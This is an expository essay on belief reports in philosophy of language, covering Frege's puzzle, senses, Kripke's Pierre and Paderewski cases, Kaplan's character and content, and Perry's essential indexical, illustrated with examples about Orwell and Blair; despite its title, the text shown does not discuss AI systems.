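# What a belief report says: semantic content, mental representation, and the beliefs of AI systems

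## The puzzle about two names for one thing

A belief report is a sentence of the form "A believes that p", such as "Ana believes that George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm*". A speaker (the reporter) uses it to describe what someone (the believer) believes, and the words after "believes", the that-clause, specify the belief. Philosophers of language group belief reports with reports of knowledge, hope and doubt as propositional attitude reports. Most theories of how these reports work start from Frege's puzzle, a problem that the German logician Gottlob Frege published in 1892. The puzzle arises because one thing can have two names, and a person can understand both without knowing that they name the same thing.

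Ana has read *Animal Farm*, with "George Orwell" on the cover. She has also read about a colonial policeman in Burma named Eric Blair. She doesn't know that "George Orwell" was Blair's pen name, so she accepts "George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm*" and rejects "Eric Blair wrote *Animal Farm*". Her English is normal, and she has made no logical mistake.

Some terms first. The reference of a name is the thing it stands for, so "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" have the same reference, and philosophers call them coreferring names. The semantic content of an expression is what it contributes, by the rules of the language and the context, to the conditions under which a speaker who uses it says something true. The content of a whole sentence is a proposition. On one common view, the sentence Ana accepts expresses a singular proposition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional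 Attitude Reports* defines as a proposition that is about an object because it has the object itself as a constituent. One can picture it as a pair, a man and a property:

⟨Orwell, having written *Animal Farm*⟩

"The author of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* wrote *Animal Farm*" expresses a different, general proposition, which concerns Orwell only because he happens to fit the description. The pair contains no description, and replacing "Orwell" with "Blair" leaves it unchanged because both names refer to the same man.

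### An identity that is news

Anyone who understands "George Orwell is George Orwell" can see that it is true without any investigation. "George Orwell is Eric Blair" would surprise Ana, and she would have to investigate to find out that it is true. Frege thought that identities like the second contain "valuable extensions of our knowledge". But if a name means only the man who bears it, both sentences mean that a certain man is himself, and it is hard to see how Ana could learn anything from the second that she could not learn from the first.

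Gray's *Cognitive Significance* traces the problem to a clash between two theses. Millianism, named after John Stuart Mill, holds that the meaning of a proper name is its referent. The other thesis is that the meaning of a sentence determines its cognitive significance, a loose term for things like the evidence a speaker would want before accepting the sentence and the state of mind she could express with it. Identity sentences make the clash vivid, but it also arises without them. The two sentences about *Animal Farm* are not identities, and Ana would still want different evidence for each. Questions show the same contrast. If she and a friend have been talking about Orwell, "Did Blair write anything else?" will strike her as a change of subject.

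The contrast can survive even in someone who knows the identity. Suppose Ana's friend Ben believes that Orwell is Blair but has no idea where the man was born. Tell him "Orwell was born in India. But Orwell is not Blair." If he accepts all of it, he has no reason afterwards to say that Blair was born in India. Tell him instead "Blair was born in India. But Orwell is not Blair", and he will say exactly that. The second sentence is the same in both cases, so the difference seems to come from the first, which Ben heard while he still took the two names to stand for one man. (The case is Gray's, with Orwell in place of Bob Dylan.)

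The case so far needs explaining, but it involves no contradiction. Gray points out that nobody has a precise account of cognitive significance, so we cannot rely much on the thesis that meaning determines it. Many philosophers also came to think in the 1970s that a name gets its reference from a chain of earlier uses going back to a first naming. If so, two chains can lead to the same man without the speaker knowing it, and two names could share a meaning for Ana even though she couldn't tell that they did just by thinking.

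### Four claims that cannot all be true

The other form of the puzzle is harder to live with. It concerns reports of what Ana believes:

(O) Ana believes that George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm*.

(B) Ana believes that Eric Blair wrote *Animal Farm*.

People who hear Ana's story tend to accept O and reject B. Yet a rule of classical logic leads from O to B. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* formulates it, from "a is b" and a sentence containing "a", we may infer the same sentence with "b" in place of "a". For example, Istanbul is Constantinople, and Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople does too. By the same rule, B follows from O and "George Orwell is Eric Blair".

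Ana does not know that Orwell is Blair, which explains why she would not draw the conclusion herself. But her ignorance does not block the reporter's inference, because her knowing the identity is not one of its premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the rule even implies that she does know it. Ana surely realises that Orwell is Orwell, so by swapping one name we can infer that she realises that Orwell is Blair.

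Swapping names sometimes fails for a reason everyone understands. "Orwell" has six letters and "Blair" has five, so the swap fails here because a name in quotation marks no longer stands for the man. The American philosopher W. V. Quine suggested taking seriously the idea that belief reports contain a disguised quotation, so that O would concern Ana's attitude to an English sentence. But a Czech speaker who knows no English can believe that Orwell wrote *Animal Farm* without having any view about English sentences. Another of Quine's examples is more suggestive. The painter Giorgione was also called Barbarelli, and "Giorgione is so-called because of his size" is true, while the same sentence with "Barbarelli" is false. Both names stand for the painter in the ordinary way, but "so" refers to whichever name is used. Perhaps something unspoken in a belief report also changes with the choice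 of name.

To see what room there is for such proposals, it helps to lay the assumptions out:

- *Bearer*: a name contributes only its bearer to the content of a sentence, inside a that-clause as well as outside one.
- *Composition*: the content of a whole depends only on the contents of its parts and their arrangement.
- *Relation*: "A believes that p" is true just when A stands in the relation of believing to the content of the that-clause.
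- *Difference*: O is true and B is false.

The derivation takes four steps.

1. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" have the same bearer, so by Bearer they contribute the same thing.
2. The two sentences about *Animal Farm* are otherwise alike, word for word. By Composition they have the same content. Call it p.
3. By Relation, O is true just when Ana believes p, and B is true just when Ana believes p.
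4. So O and B are true together or false together, which contradicts Difference.

Any three of the claims rule out the fourth, yet there is a reason to hold each one. Bearer is the simplest account of how a name affects whether a sentence is true. It also fits the fact, stressed by Kripke (1979) in *A Puzzle About Belief*, that people who can say nothing more about Cicero than "a famous Roman orator" can still use the name to refer to him. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry supports Composition by appealing to language learning, since nobody could master a language by memorising the meaning of each sentence separately. Relation makes sense of remarks like "Ana believes what Ben said", where there seems to be one thing that Ben said and Ana believes.

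Philosophers part ways over which claim to drop:

- Frege drops Bearer: a name also has a sense, a way of presenting its bearer, and in a that-clause the sense is what counts.
- Those who use David Kaplan's notion of character, a rule that takes a context of use to a content, drop Relation if they think reports are sensitive to character, and Difference if they do not.
- Mark Crimmins and John Perry drop Relation: the truth of a report can also depend on which mental representation of the man Ana is using.
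- Nathan Salmon drops Difference: B is true, and a speaker who utters it merely suggests something false.
- Defenders of the Cartesian theory, on which what a person thinks does not depend on the existence of particular things outside her, have to drop Relation wherever the content of the that-clause includes such a thing.

### How good is the evidence that the reports differ?

Difference rests on an inference, though it looks like a plain observation. Kripke makes the inference explicit with his disquotational principle: if a normal English speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to "p", then she believes that p. Ana assents to "George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm*" and to "Eric Blair did not write *Animal Farm*". So she believes that Orwell wrote it and believes that Blair did not. If a reporter may swap the names, then she also believes that Blair did write it, and so holds both a belief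 and its negation, though she could not find an error by reflection alone.

A stronger version of the principle adds that someone who is not disposed to assent to "p", and is not just being reticent, does not believe that p. It follows that Ana does not believe that Blair wrote *Animal Farm*, but swapping the names in O implies that she does. As Kripke observes, the contradiction is now in our beliefs about Ana rather than in her own beliefs.

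Kripke can produce the same problem without exchanging any names, so unlike many philosophers, he does not take this argument to prove that the names are not interchangeable in belief reports. Pierre, a Frenchman who speaks only French, hears about London and assents to "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours, and assents to "London is not pretty", without ever realising that "Londres" and "London" name the same city. By disquotation and ordinary translation from French, we can conclude that Pierre believes that London is pretty and believes that London is not pretty. If our normal ways of inferring beliefs from assent lead to absurdity even when no names are exchanged, it is too quick to blame the exchange of names for the absurdity in Ana's case.

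Williamson's *Epistemological Consequences of Frege Puzzles* takes the puzzle further by using synonyms. "Furze" and "gorse" are two English words for one shrub, and by any normal standard they mean the same thing. Penny learned "furze" from samples with yellow flowers and "gorse" from samples without, and does not know that they are the same plant. We would naturally say that she believes that furze has yellow flowers and deny that she believes that gorse does. But because the words share a meaning and not only a reference, Composition alone makes the two reports equivalent, unless "believes" is specially sensitive to word choice, which Williamson considers ad hoc. He concludes that, read strictly and literally, the reports have the same truth value. He thinks people judge belief reports with a rule of thumb, roughly that speakers assent to "p" if and only if they believe that p, and that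 the rule fails in these cases much as vision fails with camouflage.

That is a lot of error to attribute to competent speakers, and it would have to persist even in those who know that both names refer to the same person. Ben knows that Orwell is Blair, so he accepts both sentences about who wrote *Animal Farm*. But as long as he thinks Ana doesn't know this, he will keep accepting O and rejecting B. Gray notes that even philosophers, who have practice in separating what a sentence strictly means from what a speaker conveys with it, often cannot detect any sense in which a report like B is true. However, such judgments vary with the conversation. "Pierre thinks that London is pretty" sounds fine in a summary of his opinions about European capitals but wrong in an account of how he likes living where he does.

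Gray says that O and B differ in acceptability and leaves open whether they differ in truth. This is sensible, because the firm evidence is that people accept one report and reject the other. A theory has to explain this whether it keeps or drops Difference.

### A belief about a man, and a way of thinking of him

A reporter can use the name "Blair" and still report Ana's belief correctly by saying: "Eric Blair is someone who Ana believes wrote *Animal Farm*." The reporter uses his own words to pick out the man and attributes to Ana a belief about him, but leaves open how she thinks of him. Philosophers call this kind of report *de re* (Latin for "about the thing"), as opposed to a *de dicto* report, which is meant to capture how the believer thinks of the thing. One test, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, is that a report is *de re* if and only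 if swapping terms for the same object never changes its truth value.

Everyday sentences can often be taken either way. Zhang and Davidson give the example "Julie believes Elizabeth's poem will win the competition" in *Interpreting referential noun phrases in belief reports*. Taken *de re*, the sentence requires the poem to be Elizabeth's, but Julie may not know who wrote it. In Quine's example, Ralph sees a stranger sneaking about at night in a trench coat and takes him for a spy. The stranger is Ortcutt, the mayor, whom Ralph regards as a pillar of the community. Ralph seems to believe that the man in the trench coat is a spy but not that the mayor is.

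Frege's puzzle is about the *de dicto* reading, and Kripke explicitly sets the *de re* reading aside. But the distinction does not solve the puzzle, because someone who drops Difference can grant that there are two wordings and still hold that they are equivalent for names. On this view, believing that Blair wrote *Animal Farm* is the same as believing, of Blair, that he wrote it.

### What the reporter says and what the believer thinks

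Ana's case raises a question about language and a question about psychology. The first is what a reporter strictly says in uttering O or B. The second is what in Ana's mind explains why she accepts one sentence and rejects the other. Relation makes the two questions easy to confuse, because it takes the content of the reporter's that-clause to be what Ana believes. But answering one does not answer the other without further argument.

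People who report a belief choose their own words for it. Suppose Orwell were alive and said, "Ana believes that I wrote *Animal Farm*." His report would be true, even though Ana does not think of him as "I". Williamson makes the same point with the sentence "You believe that I was born on 6 August 1955." The word "I" is associated with a first-person way of thinking, and if that way of thinking were part of the belief he attributes to you, he would be saying that you have a belief about your own birthday. Nobody can understand the sentence that way. Words in a that-clause mean what the reporter means by them. A Fregean can reply that the believer's way of thinking need only be suitably related to the reporter's, but would then have to say what the relation is.

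Drawing conclusions about language from psychology is no easier. Suppose that Ana can accept one sentence and reject the other because she has two mental symbols for one man. This is a hypothesis about what believing is, and as Gray says of views of this type, it makes no new prediction about belief reports until someone adds a claim about what reports mean. Salmon accepts such a picture of the mind but denies that reports encode any of it. Richard Heck has tried to connect the psychology to the language by arguing that psychological role distinguishes one belief from another, and that ordinary language has ways of specifying beliefs that respect those distinctions. In *Russellianism unencumbered*, McCullagh (2016) disputes that the that-clause is the device Heck needs, and thinks there are much better candidates.

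A true report may also reveal little about the believer. In an example adapted from Kaplan, Ana assumes that one spy is shorter than all the others, so she is confident that the shortest spy is a spy. That spy is in fact Ortcutt, and philosophers disagree about whether she therefore believes, of Ortcutt, that he is a spy. Some say she does, which makes a true *de re* report compatible with her never having heard of him. Others say she must stand in some real cognitive relation to him, such as having seen him or heard his name. In *Singular Thoughts and De Re Attitude Reports*, Openshaw discusses the common opinion that philosophers must stop requiring acquaintance with a thing if true *de re* reports are to be any guide to who has thoughts directly about it. He argues that this opinion rests on poorly motivated claims about how people talk about attitudes.

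## Frege's answer and the problem that senses vary between people

Frege's answer to the puzzle relies on the sense of a name, which determines what the name refers to. Different senses can determine the same referent, so two names for one man can differ in sense. Sentences also have senses, which Frege called thoughts. He held that a sentence has a reference too, which is its truth value.

On this view, we can work out whether a sentence is true from what its parts refer to. The phrase "wrote *Animal Farm*" stands for a function that takes a person and returns true or false. For Orwell, it returns true, whichever of his names we use. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this method fails for verbs like "hopes" and "believes". If the that-clause in O referred to a truth value, "believes" would take truth values as input. The sentences about Orwell and Blair have the same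 truth value, so O and B would be either both true or both false. All true sentences have the same truth value, so anyone who believed one truth would believe every truth.

Frege's solution was that words change their reference when they come after a verb like "believes". There they refer to the senses they usually have. Suppose the sense of "George Orwell" is *the satirist whom English schools teach*, and the sense of "Eric Blair" is *the policeman in the book about Burma*. Then Ana's two reports work like this:

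1. On its own, "George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm*" is true because the name refers to a man and that man wrote the book.
2. In O, the name refers to its usual sense. The that-clause refers to the thought that the satirist whom English schools teach wrote *Animal Farm*.
3. In B, the that-clause refers to the thought that the policeman in the book about Burma wrote *Animal Farm*.
4. These are different thoughts. Ana believes one of them and rejects the other, so O is true and B is false.

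Frege's theory has three advantages. It keeps the rule that lets us swap names for the same thing, because the step from O to B misapplies that rule. The names refer to the man in "George Orwell is Eric Blair", but to two different senses in the belief reports. The difference in sense also explains why the identity is news to Ana, so a single hypothesis covers both forms of the puzzle. Finally, Ana is rational on this theory, since the thought she accepts does not contradict the one she rejects.

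Descriptions also support Frege's view. Ana can believe that the author of *Animal Farm* was a satirist without believing that the author of *Burmese Days* was, though Orwell wrote both. Even Kripke, who doubts that we can conclude anything about names from such cases, accepts that descriptions of the same thing are not interchangeable in belief reports. So any account of belief reports needs something finer than reference for descriptions, and it is natural to try the same for names.

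### Two objections to senses

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that if we could recover our "semantic innocence" from before Frege, we would find it "plainly incredible" that words refer to something different in a that-clause. Pronouns seem to support his view. In "Ana believes that Orwell wrote *Animal Farm*, and he did", the word "he" refers to a man and seems to get its reference from "Orwell". But on Frege's theory, "Orwell" refers to a sense in that sentence, so a pronoun that got its reference from "Orwell" would refer to a sense rather than to the man.

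I think this objection does less damage than it first appears to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this objection counts against Frege's claim that words change their reference in belief reports, but not against his claim that they have senses. A follower of Frege can say that "Orwell" refers to the man throughout, and that "believes" is sensitive to both the sense and the reference of the words after it. Dropping the change of reference also avoids a problem with nested reports. If the reference did change, the name in "Ben doubts that Ana believes that Orwell wrote *Animal Farm*" would have to refer to a sense of a sense, and it is hard to say what that could be.

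Kripke's modal argument opposes the view that the sense of a name is the meaning of a description. Suppose "Aristotle" means "the pupil of Plato who taught Alexander the Great". Then it would be a necessary truth that Aristotle, if he existed, taught Alexander. But Aristotle could have died as a boy and taught nobody, and when we describe that possibility we are still talking about him. So the name does not mean the same as the description. A Fregean can retreat to the claim that the description only fixes whom the name refers to, and Kripke grants that one could combine this with his view of necessity. But this weaker claim also has a problem, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a hoax website reporting that Aristotle lied about having taught Alexander. Historians would be outraged and would ask to see the documents. If the description fixed the reference, they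 could dismiss the story without looking, because "Aristotle" could only refer to someone who had taught Alexander.

### Whose sense does a report use?

A different objection draws on a footnote in Frege's 1892 paper, where he remarked that people may differ about the sense of "Aristotle". One speaker might identify Aristotle as the teacher of Alexander, and another as the philosopher from Stagira who studied with Plato. For the second speaker, but not for the first, it is true by definition that Aristotle came from Stagira. Frege tolerated such differences in everyday language so long as the reference stayed the same, though he thought a perfect language would not contain them. Michael Dummett, a leading interpreter of Frege, denied that Frege took senses to be descriptions. Kripke replies that Frege's examples of names fit the view that he did.

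The footnote is in tension with Frege's view that people can share thoughts. In a passage quoted in *Frege on sense and reference*, he argued that if each thought belonged to one mind, there would be "no science common to many on which many could work". Attaching different senses to "Aristotle" does not make people's thoughts private, since two people can still grasp the same thought. But they may express different thoughts with the same sentence, and a reporter has only sentences to work with.

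This is the variance problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the problem of variability in sense. It arises because four claims conflict:

1. The that-clause of a report refers to the thought that its words express for the reporter.
2. The report is true only if the believer believes exactly that thought.
3. People attach different senses to the same name, so one sentence can express different thoughts for different people.
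4. Reports containing names are often true even though the reporter and the believer attach different senses to them.

Carla, a librarian, thinks of Orwell as the author of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. She utters O. If the that-clause has the sense she gives it, she is saying that Ana believes that the author of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* wrote *Animal Farm*. Ana has never heard of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, so Carla's report would be false, but nobody would correct Carla for that reason.

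A stranger difficulty arises if Ben, who knows that Orwell is Blair, makes no distinction between the two names. They then have the same sense for him, so when he utters O and B, both that-clauses refer to the same thought. Yet Ben accepts O and rejects B, and Frege introduced senses to explain judgments like his. Kripke makes the same point about Cicero and Tully, arguing that if Frege's theory is right, the usual argument for it from belief reports cannot be stated straightforwardly. He allows that a reporter could find out the believer's two senses and invent a new name for each, but people don't report beliefs this way.

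Perhaps, then, the that-clause has the believer's sense. This gives the right results for Carla and Ben, but it means that Carla often doesn't know which thought she is attributing to Ana. It also leaves out believers who don't have the reporter's word. Marie, a Frenchwoman who speaks no English, can believe that London is pretty, but she attaches no sense to "London". We could instead use the sense she attaches to the French translation, "Londres". But then we need to know what makes "Londres" the right translation. It can't be that the two words have the same sense, because Marie and the reporter may think of the city quite differently.

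A report about several people makes the problem worse. Carla looks round her reading group and says "Everyone here believes that Orwell was English." One member knows him from his novels, another from his essays on Spain, and a third from a photograph. If Carla's sense counts, her report is true only if they all think of him as she does. If each member's own sense counts, the sentence works like "Everyone here loves their mother", which can be true without there being one mother they all love. Carla's report would then not imply that there is one thing everyone in the group believes, but it does seem to imply this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar failure with "I". If Bill says "I am happy" and Lois believes him, then surely Bill said something that Lois believes, but a Fregean has trouble saying what it is.

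The sense that one person attaches to a name may also change over time. At fifteen, Ana knows Orwell as the author of one short novel. By forty she has read the essays and has forgotten where she first saw his name. She says "I have always believed that Orwell was English." If the sense of the name has grown with her reading, the that-clause refers to a thought that she could not have had at fifteen, and she is wrong about her own past. She would also find it hard to change her mind about Orwell, because the thought she now rejects might not be the one she used to accept. A Fregean can reply that only some of her information defines the name, and that the rest is ordinary belief about the man. Kripke says that this distinction "may well seem fictitious". Ana never drew it, and she could forget whatever once defined the name for her and still use the name.

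### Three ways to repair the theory

The most direct reply is that the relevant sense belongs to the community. What English speakers in general believe about Orwell might fix the reference of his name, even if each speaker knows only part of it. Carla, Ana and the whole reading group then share a sense, which stays the same when any one of them learns or forgets something about him.

This works well for "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", two old names for Venus, because by convention one named the planet seen in the evening and the other the planet seen in the morning. It may work for "Orwell" and "Blair", since one is a pen name. But Kripke finds no conventional difference between "Cicero" and "Tully", or between "Holland" and "the Netherlands". Someone can still accept "Holland is a beautiful country" and reject "The Netherlands is a beautiful country". When a community knows that two names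 refer to the same thing, it tends to hold the same beliefs about that thing under both names, so their public senses are likely to be the same where a Fregean needs them to differ.

A person may also associate the same description with two different names. Many people who have heard of Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann could say only that each was a leading physicist. They can still wonder whether the two names refer to the same man, and they could wonder this even about two names that do. So something other than a difference in descriptions must distinguish the names for them.

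Liu (2013), in *The Two-Component Theory of Proper Names and Kripke's Puzzle*, argues that "Nixon" means "an individual called 'Nixon'" for everyone, and that each speaker adds the descriptions she would give if asked which Nixon she meant. Liu thinks these descriptions are necessary because people so often share names. For example, a museum guide may attribute a painting to Giacometti, meaning the sculptor's father, and a visitor who has heard only of the sculptor will take the remark to be about the sculptor and repeat it that way. But the theory makes no progress on the variance problem. The shared meaning is too general to be what Ana believes, since any author called "Orwell" would fit it, and the descriptions that narrow it down vary from person to person just as Frege's senses do.

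Another option is to count Carla's report as true if Ana's way of thinking of Orwell is similar enough to Carla's, even if it isn't exactly the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the required similarity must be looser than sameness of sense but stricter than sameness of reference, and that a standard in between may be hard to find. Similarity of description gives the wrong result. Suppose Carla knows Orwell mainly from *Burmese Days* and thinks of him as the former policeman who wrote about Burma. Her sense for "Orwell" is then closer to Ana's sense for "Blair" than to Ana's sense for "Orwell", so by this standard O as Carla uses it would attribute to Ana a belief that she lacks. Yet we still count Carla's O as true, apparently because she and Ana use the same name.

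A Fregean could let the choice of name count towards similarity. Graeme Forbes does something like this by requiring the reporter's sentence to be a counterpart of a sentence that the believer would use to express her belief. This repair is promising, but it gives up part of the original theory's appeal, because the that-clause no longer simply picks out the thing believed. Whether a report is true now depends largely on a matching relation, as it does in theories that match reports to types of mental representation.

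The remaining option is senses that do not describe the bearer's deeds or looks. One candidate is the chain of uses that links a speaker's name to its bearer. English speakers largely share the chain for "Orwell", so they could share a sense even if their information about him differs greatly. Kripke does not rule out calling the chain a sense, but he thinks its role supports Mill's view, because someone who learns a name from others only has to keep its reference the same. Ana also knows almost nothing about the chains behind her names, so it is unclear how a difference between those chains could explain her reasoning.

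Mental files are another candidate. Forbes proposed that people keep their information about each object in a separate dossier, and that the sense of "Orwell" is, roughly, *the subject of this dossier*. Ana has two dossiers for one man, which explains her behaviour well. But "this dossier" refers to a different dossier for each thinker. If that makes the senses different, no two people share one, and the variance problem arises for every name. In that case, this proposal also needs a matching relation.

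### Pierre and Paderewski

Kripke's example is Pierre, who assents to "Londres est jolie" and later to "London is not pretty". A Fregean might say that Pierre's two thoughts are consistent because he learned different facts about the city under each name, and so attaches a different sense to each. Kripke replies that the puzzle remains even if Pierre associates the same facts with both names. Pierre could believe, in French, that "Londres" is the capital of "Angleterre" and contains "le Palais de Buckingham", and later learn the same facts about "London" in English. He can still take Londres and London to be two cities, provided he also takes England and Angleterre to be two countries and supposes that there are two palaces. A description theorist would have to replace these names with further descriptions, and Kripke sees no reason to think that this process ends in descriptions free of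 names.

Besides, describing Pierre's two ways of thinking does not answer the question whether he believes that London is pretty. Kripke considers four answers about what Pierre believes once he lives in London:

- He believes only that it is not pretty. Then he has given up his old belief, though he repeats everything he ever said in French and insists that he has not changed his mind.
- He believes only that it is pretty. But if an electric shock wiped out his French and his memories of France, he would be just like his neighbours, who believe that London is not pretty. Losing memories cannot have given him a new belief.
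- He believes neither. This answer has both of the problems just described.
- He believes both. Then he contradicts himself, though he may be a leading logician and could not discover the mistake by logic alone.

The last answer also makes his reasoning hard to explain. Suppose that in France he had said only that if New York is pretty, London is too. Together with "London is not pretty", this implies that New York is not pretty. Pierre seems to believe both premises, but he would commit a fallacy if he drew the conclusion.

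Refusing to translate names would not be enough to avoid the problem. If we said that Pierre believes that *Londres* is pretty, we would also have to leave "lapin" untranslated, since Pierre could make the same mistake about "lapin" and "rabbit" that Penny makes about "furze" and "gorse". Translation can even support swapping names. Hebrew has two names for Germany, which Kripke writes as "Ashkenaz" and "Germaniah". English translators render both as "Germany", so we can translate a true sentence with "Ashkenaz" into English and then back into Hebrew with "Germaniah". If translation preserves truth, the names are interchangeable, even in a belief report. But a Hebrew speaker who accepts the sentence with one name and rejects it with the other would give us the usual argument against interchanging them.

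Kripke's other example needs no translation. Peter learns the name "Paderewski" as the name of a famous pianist and assents to "Paderewski had musical talent". Later he hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski. Peter doubts that politicians are musical and assumes that this is someone else, so he assents to "Paderewski had no musical talent". But the pianist and the prime minister were the same man. By the principle that people believe what they sincerely assent to, Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent and believes that Paderewski had none.

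Fregeans find this less alarming than Kripke does. They can say that Peter has two names that happen to sound alike, each with its own sense, while the reporter has only one. According to an abstract reproduced by The Logic Museum, Forbes holds that the puzzle concerns only the trouble others have in reporting a confused person's beliefs. A reporter can say that Peter thinks Paderewski the pianist had talent and Paderewski the politician had none. This describes Peter well, but he uses a single public name and follows the usage of the people he learned it from. Neither the community's sense for "Paderewski" nor the chain leading back to the man clearly separates his two beliefs, so the difference between them lies in something about Peter.

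For the same reason, the example is a problem for anyone who infers beliefs from the sentences people accept, whatever their view of senses. Ana accepted and rejected different sentences, so we could hope to find a belief to match each one. But Peter accepts a sentence on one occasion and its negation on another, even though the sentence isn't ambiguous in the public language and he hasn't changed his mind.

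One response is to stop inferring belief from assent in such cases. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* defends the view that we have no principled justification for attributing either belief to Pierre, and some reason to think that he has neither. This avoids the contradiction, but defenders of this view have to explain why Marie's assent to "Londres est jolie" is good evidence of what she believes, given that Pierre's was equally good before he moved. If the difference is that Pierre now has two unconnected ways of thinking of one city, then assent is a guide to belief only for people who are not confused in this way. A reporter would need to know that a speaker is not confused before relying on the speaker's assent, and the accepted sentence alone is not enough to show this.

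## Kaplan's answer: the same content under different characters

Frege used the sense of a sentence both as the thing that several people can believe and as the explanation of why a rational person can accept one sentence and reject another. The variance problem suggests that nothing can serve both purposes. In *Demonstratives* (1977), David Kaplan came to a similar conclusion by studying words like "I", "here" and "today". He argued that these words have two kinds of meaning, which Frege had failed to distinguish.

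### Two levels of meaning

On Monday Ana says "I overslept today", and on Tuesday Ben says the same words. The words mean the same thing in one sense, because the same rules of English apply both times. But Ana and Ben have said different things, since Ana may be right and Ben wrong. Kaplan uses "content" for what each of them said with the sentence, and "character" for the rule they both followed in using it. The character of "I", for example, is the rule that it refers to whoever is speaking or writing.

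Words whose reference depends on the occasion in this way are called indexicals. The occasion of use is enough to settle what "I" and "today" refer to. Demonstratives, such as "she" and "there", usually also need a pointing gesture.

To state the theory exactly, Kaplan distinguishes contexts from circumstances. A context is a possible occasion of use, with a speaker, a time, a place and a state of the world. A circumstance is a possible situation, and we can ask whether something that somebody actually said would be true in it. The extension of a sentence is its truth value, and the extension of a name or pronoun is the thing it refers to. Then:

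- A character is a function from contexts to contents.
- A content is a function from circumstances to extensions.

So if χ is the character of a sentence, χ(c) is what someone says by using it in context c, and χ(c)(w) is the truth value of what they said in circumstance w.

For example, Ana is in a café and Carla is on the station platform across the street. Each says "I am here", then points at the other and says "She is there".

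| Speaker | "I am here" | "She is there" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, in the café | ⟨Ana, being in the café⟩ | ⟨Carla, being on the platform⟩ |
| Carla, on the platform | ⟨Carla, being on the platform⟩ | ⟨Ana, being in the café⟩ |

The entries in each column share a character but differ in content. Entries on a diagonal, such as Ana's "I am here" and Carla's "She is there", have the same content under different characters.

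The table uses pairs of a person and a property instead of functions. Kaplan also prefers pairs, because he thinks the content of "I" is simply the person speaking. Functions are a convenient simplification under which two contents count as one if they agree in every circumstance.

In a circumstance where Ana went to the library instead, the content she expressed in the café is false. Had she said "I am here" in the library, she would have spoken truly but expressed a different content. This is why nobody can utter "I am here now" falsely, even though what it expresses is hardly ever a necessary truth. Earlier theories used a single list of a world, a person, a place and a time as both context and circumstance. If they allowed only lists in which the person is at the place at that time, they made it necessary that Ana is in the café. If they allowed other lists as well, they no longer implied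 that "I am here now" cannot be uttered falsely.

"I" contributes the speaker herself to the content, rather than a description such as "the person speaking". If it contributed the description, "I do not exist" would be true in a circumstance only if the person speaking there did not exist, which is impossible. But what Ana says with "I do not exist" would be true if her parents had never met. The rule for "I" determines whom she is talking about, and whether her claim is true in another circumstance then depends on her, not on who is speaking there. Kaplan makes the same point about pointing. He points at Paul and says "He lives in Princeton". If Paul and Charles had swapped places and disguised themselves as each other, the same gesture would have picked out Charles. But Kaplan's actual claim would have been true in that situation only if Paul lived in Princeton.

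### One content, two ways of believing it

Kaplan imagines seeing in a window the reflection of a man whose trousers seem to be on fire. At first he thinks "His trousers are on fire" and may feel little urgency. Then he realises he is looking at himself and thinks "My trousers are on fire". Both thoughts have the same content, because they attribute the same property to the same man. He believed that content all along, but he starts beating out the flames only when he believes it under the character of "My trousers are on fire".

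Kaplan concludes that the object of a thought is its content, and that the thought's cognitive significance is its character. He supports the second claim with a thought experiment about twins, Castor and Pollux. Scientists raise them in identical surroundings and correct their brains whenever they begin to differ. Each twin sincerely says "My brother was born before I was." Castor is right and Pollux is wrong, so they believe different contents. Yet they seem to be in the same cognitive state, and they share the character of their sentence. Kaplan admits that this suggests his conclusion but does not prove it. He also has to stipulate that neither twin uses proper names for himself or his brother, since only one of them would accept "I am Castor".

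Kaplan takes his other support, which comes from behaviour, from Perry's *Frege on Demonstratives* (1977). If you and I each think "A bear is about to attack me", we believe different contents, but we both curl up and keep still. If we both believe that a bear is about to attack me, we believe the same content, but I curl up and you run for help. So character is a better guide to what people will do than content is.

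Kaplan's account improves on Frege's treatment of "I". Frege said that everyone is presented to himself in a special way in which he is presented to nobody else, and concluded that some thoughts about oneself cannot be communicated. Kaplan explains this special way by saying that everyone thinks of himself under the character of "I". All English speakers know this character, but each can use it to refer only to himself. Perry points out a similar difficulty for Frege about "today". If the word supplied a sense that completed a thought about a particular day, that sense would have to change at midnight. But what we know when we understand "today" does not change from one day to the next.

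People also don't need any special knowledge of a thing to have a belief with that thing in its content. Kaplan's example is a kidnapped heiress in the boot of a car, who doesn't know where she is or what time it is. She can still think "It is quiet here now" and thereby believe something about that very place and time.

### What Perry's work on "I" adds

Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. Eventually he realised he was that shopper, and stopped to straighten the sack in his own trolley. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), he asks what he came to believe at that moment.

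Perry's new belief seems to be "I am making a mess", but that sentence doesn't identify a proposition that is simply true or false, because it would have been false if someone else had said it. If we replace "I" with another way of picking out Perry, the belief no longer explains what he did. "I came to believe that John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if we add that he also believed "I am John Perry", which uses "I" again.

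Perry gives two arguments against explaining his belief by some description he had of himself, such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi". First, believing that this philosopher was making a mess would make him stop only if he also believed that he was that philosopher. Second, he might have forgotten that he had shaved and that he was in a different supermarket. The description would then fit nobody, but his belief that he was making a mess would still be true.

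A *de re* belief about himself is also not enough to explain what he did, because he could have had one and carried on round the aisle. With mirrors at the ends of the aisle, he could have seen his reflection, taken it for another shopper, and believed of the man he saw, who was in fact himself, that he was making a mess. Perry therefore separates the object of a belief from the belief state, the condition a person is in when he believes it. People in the same belief state can believe different things, and the state, rather than the object, explains their actions.

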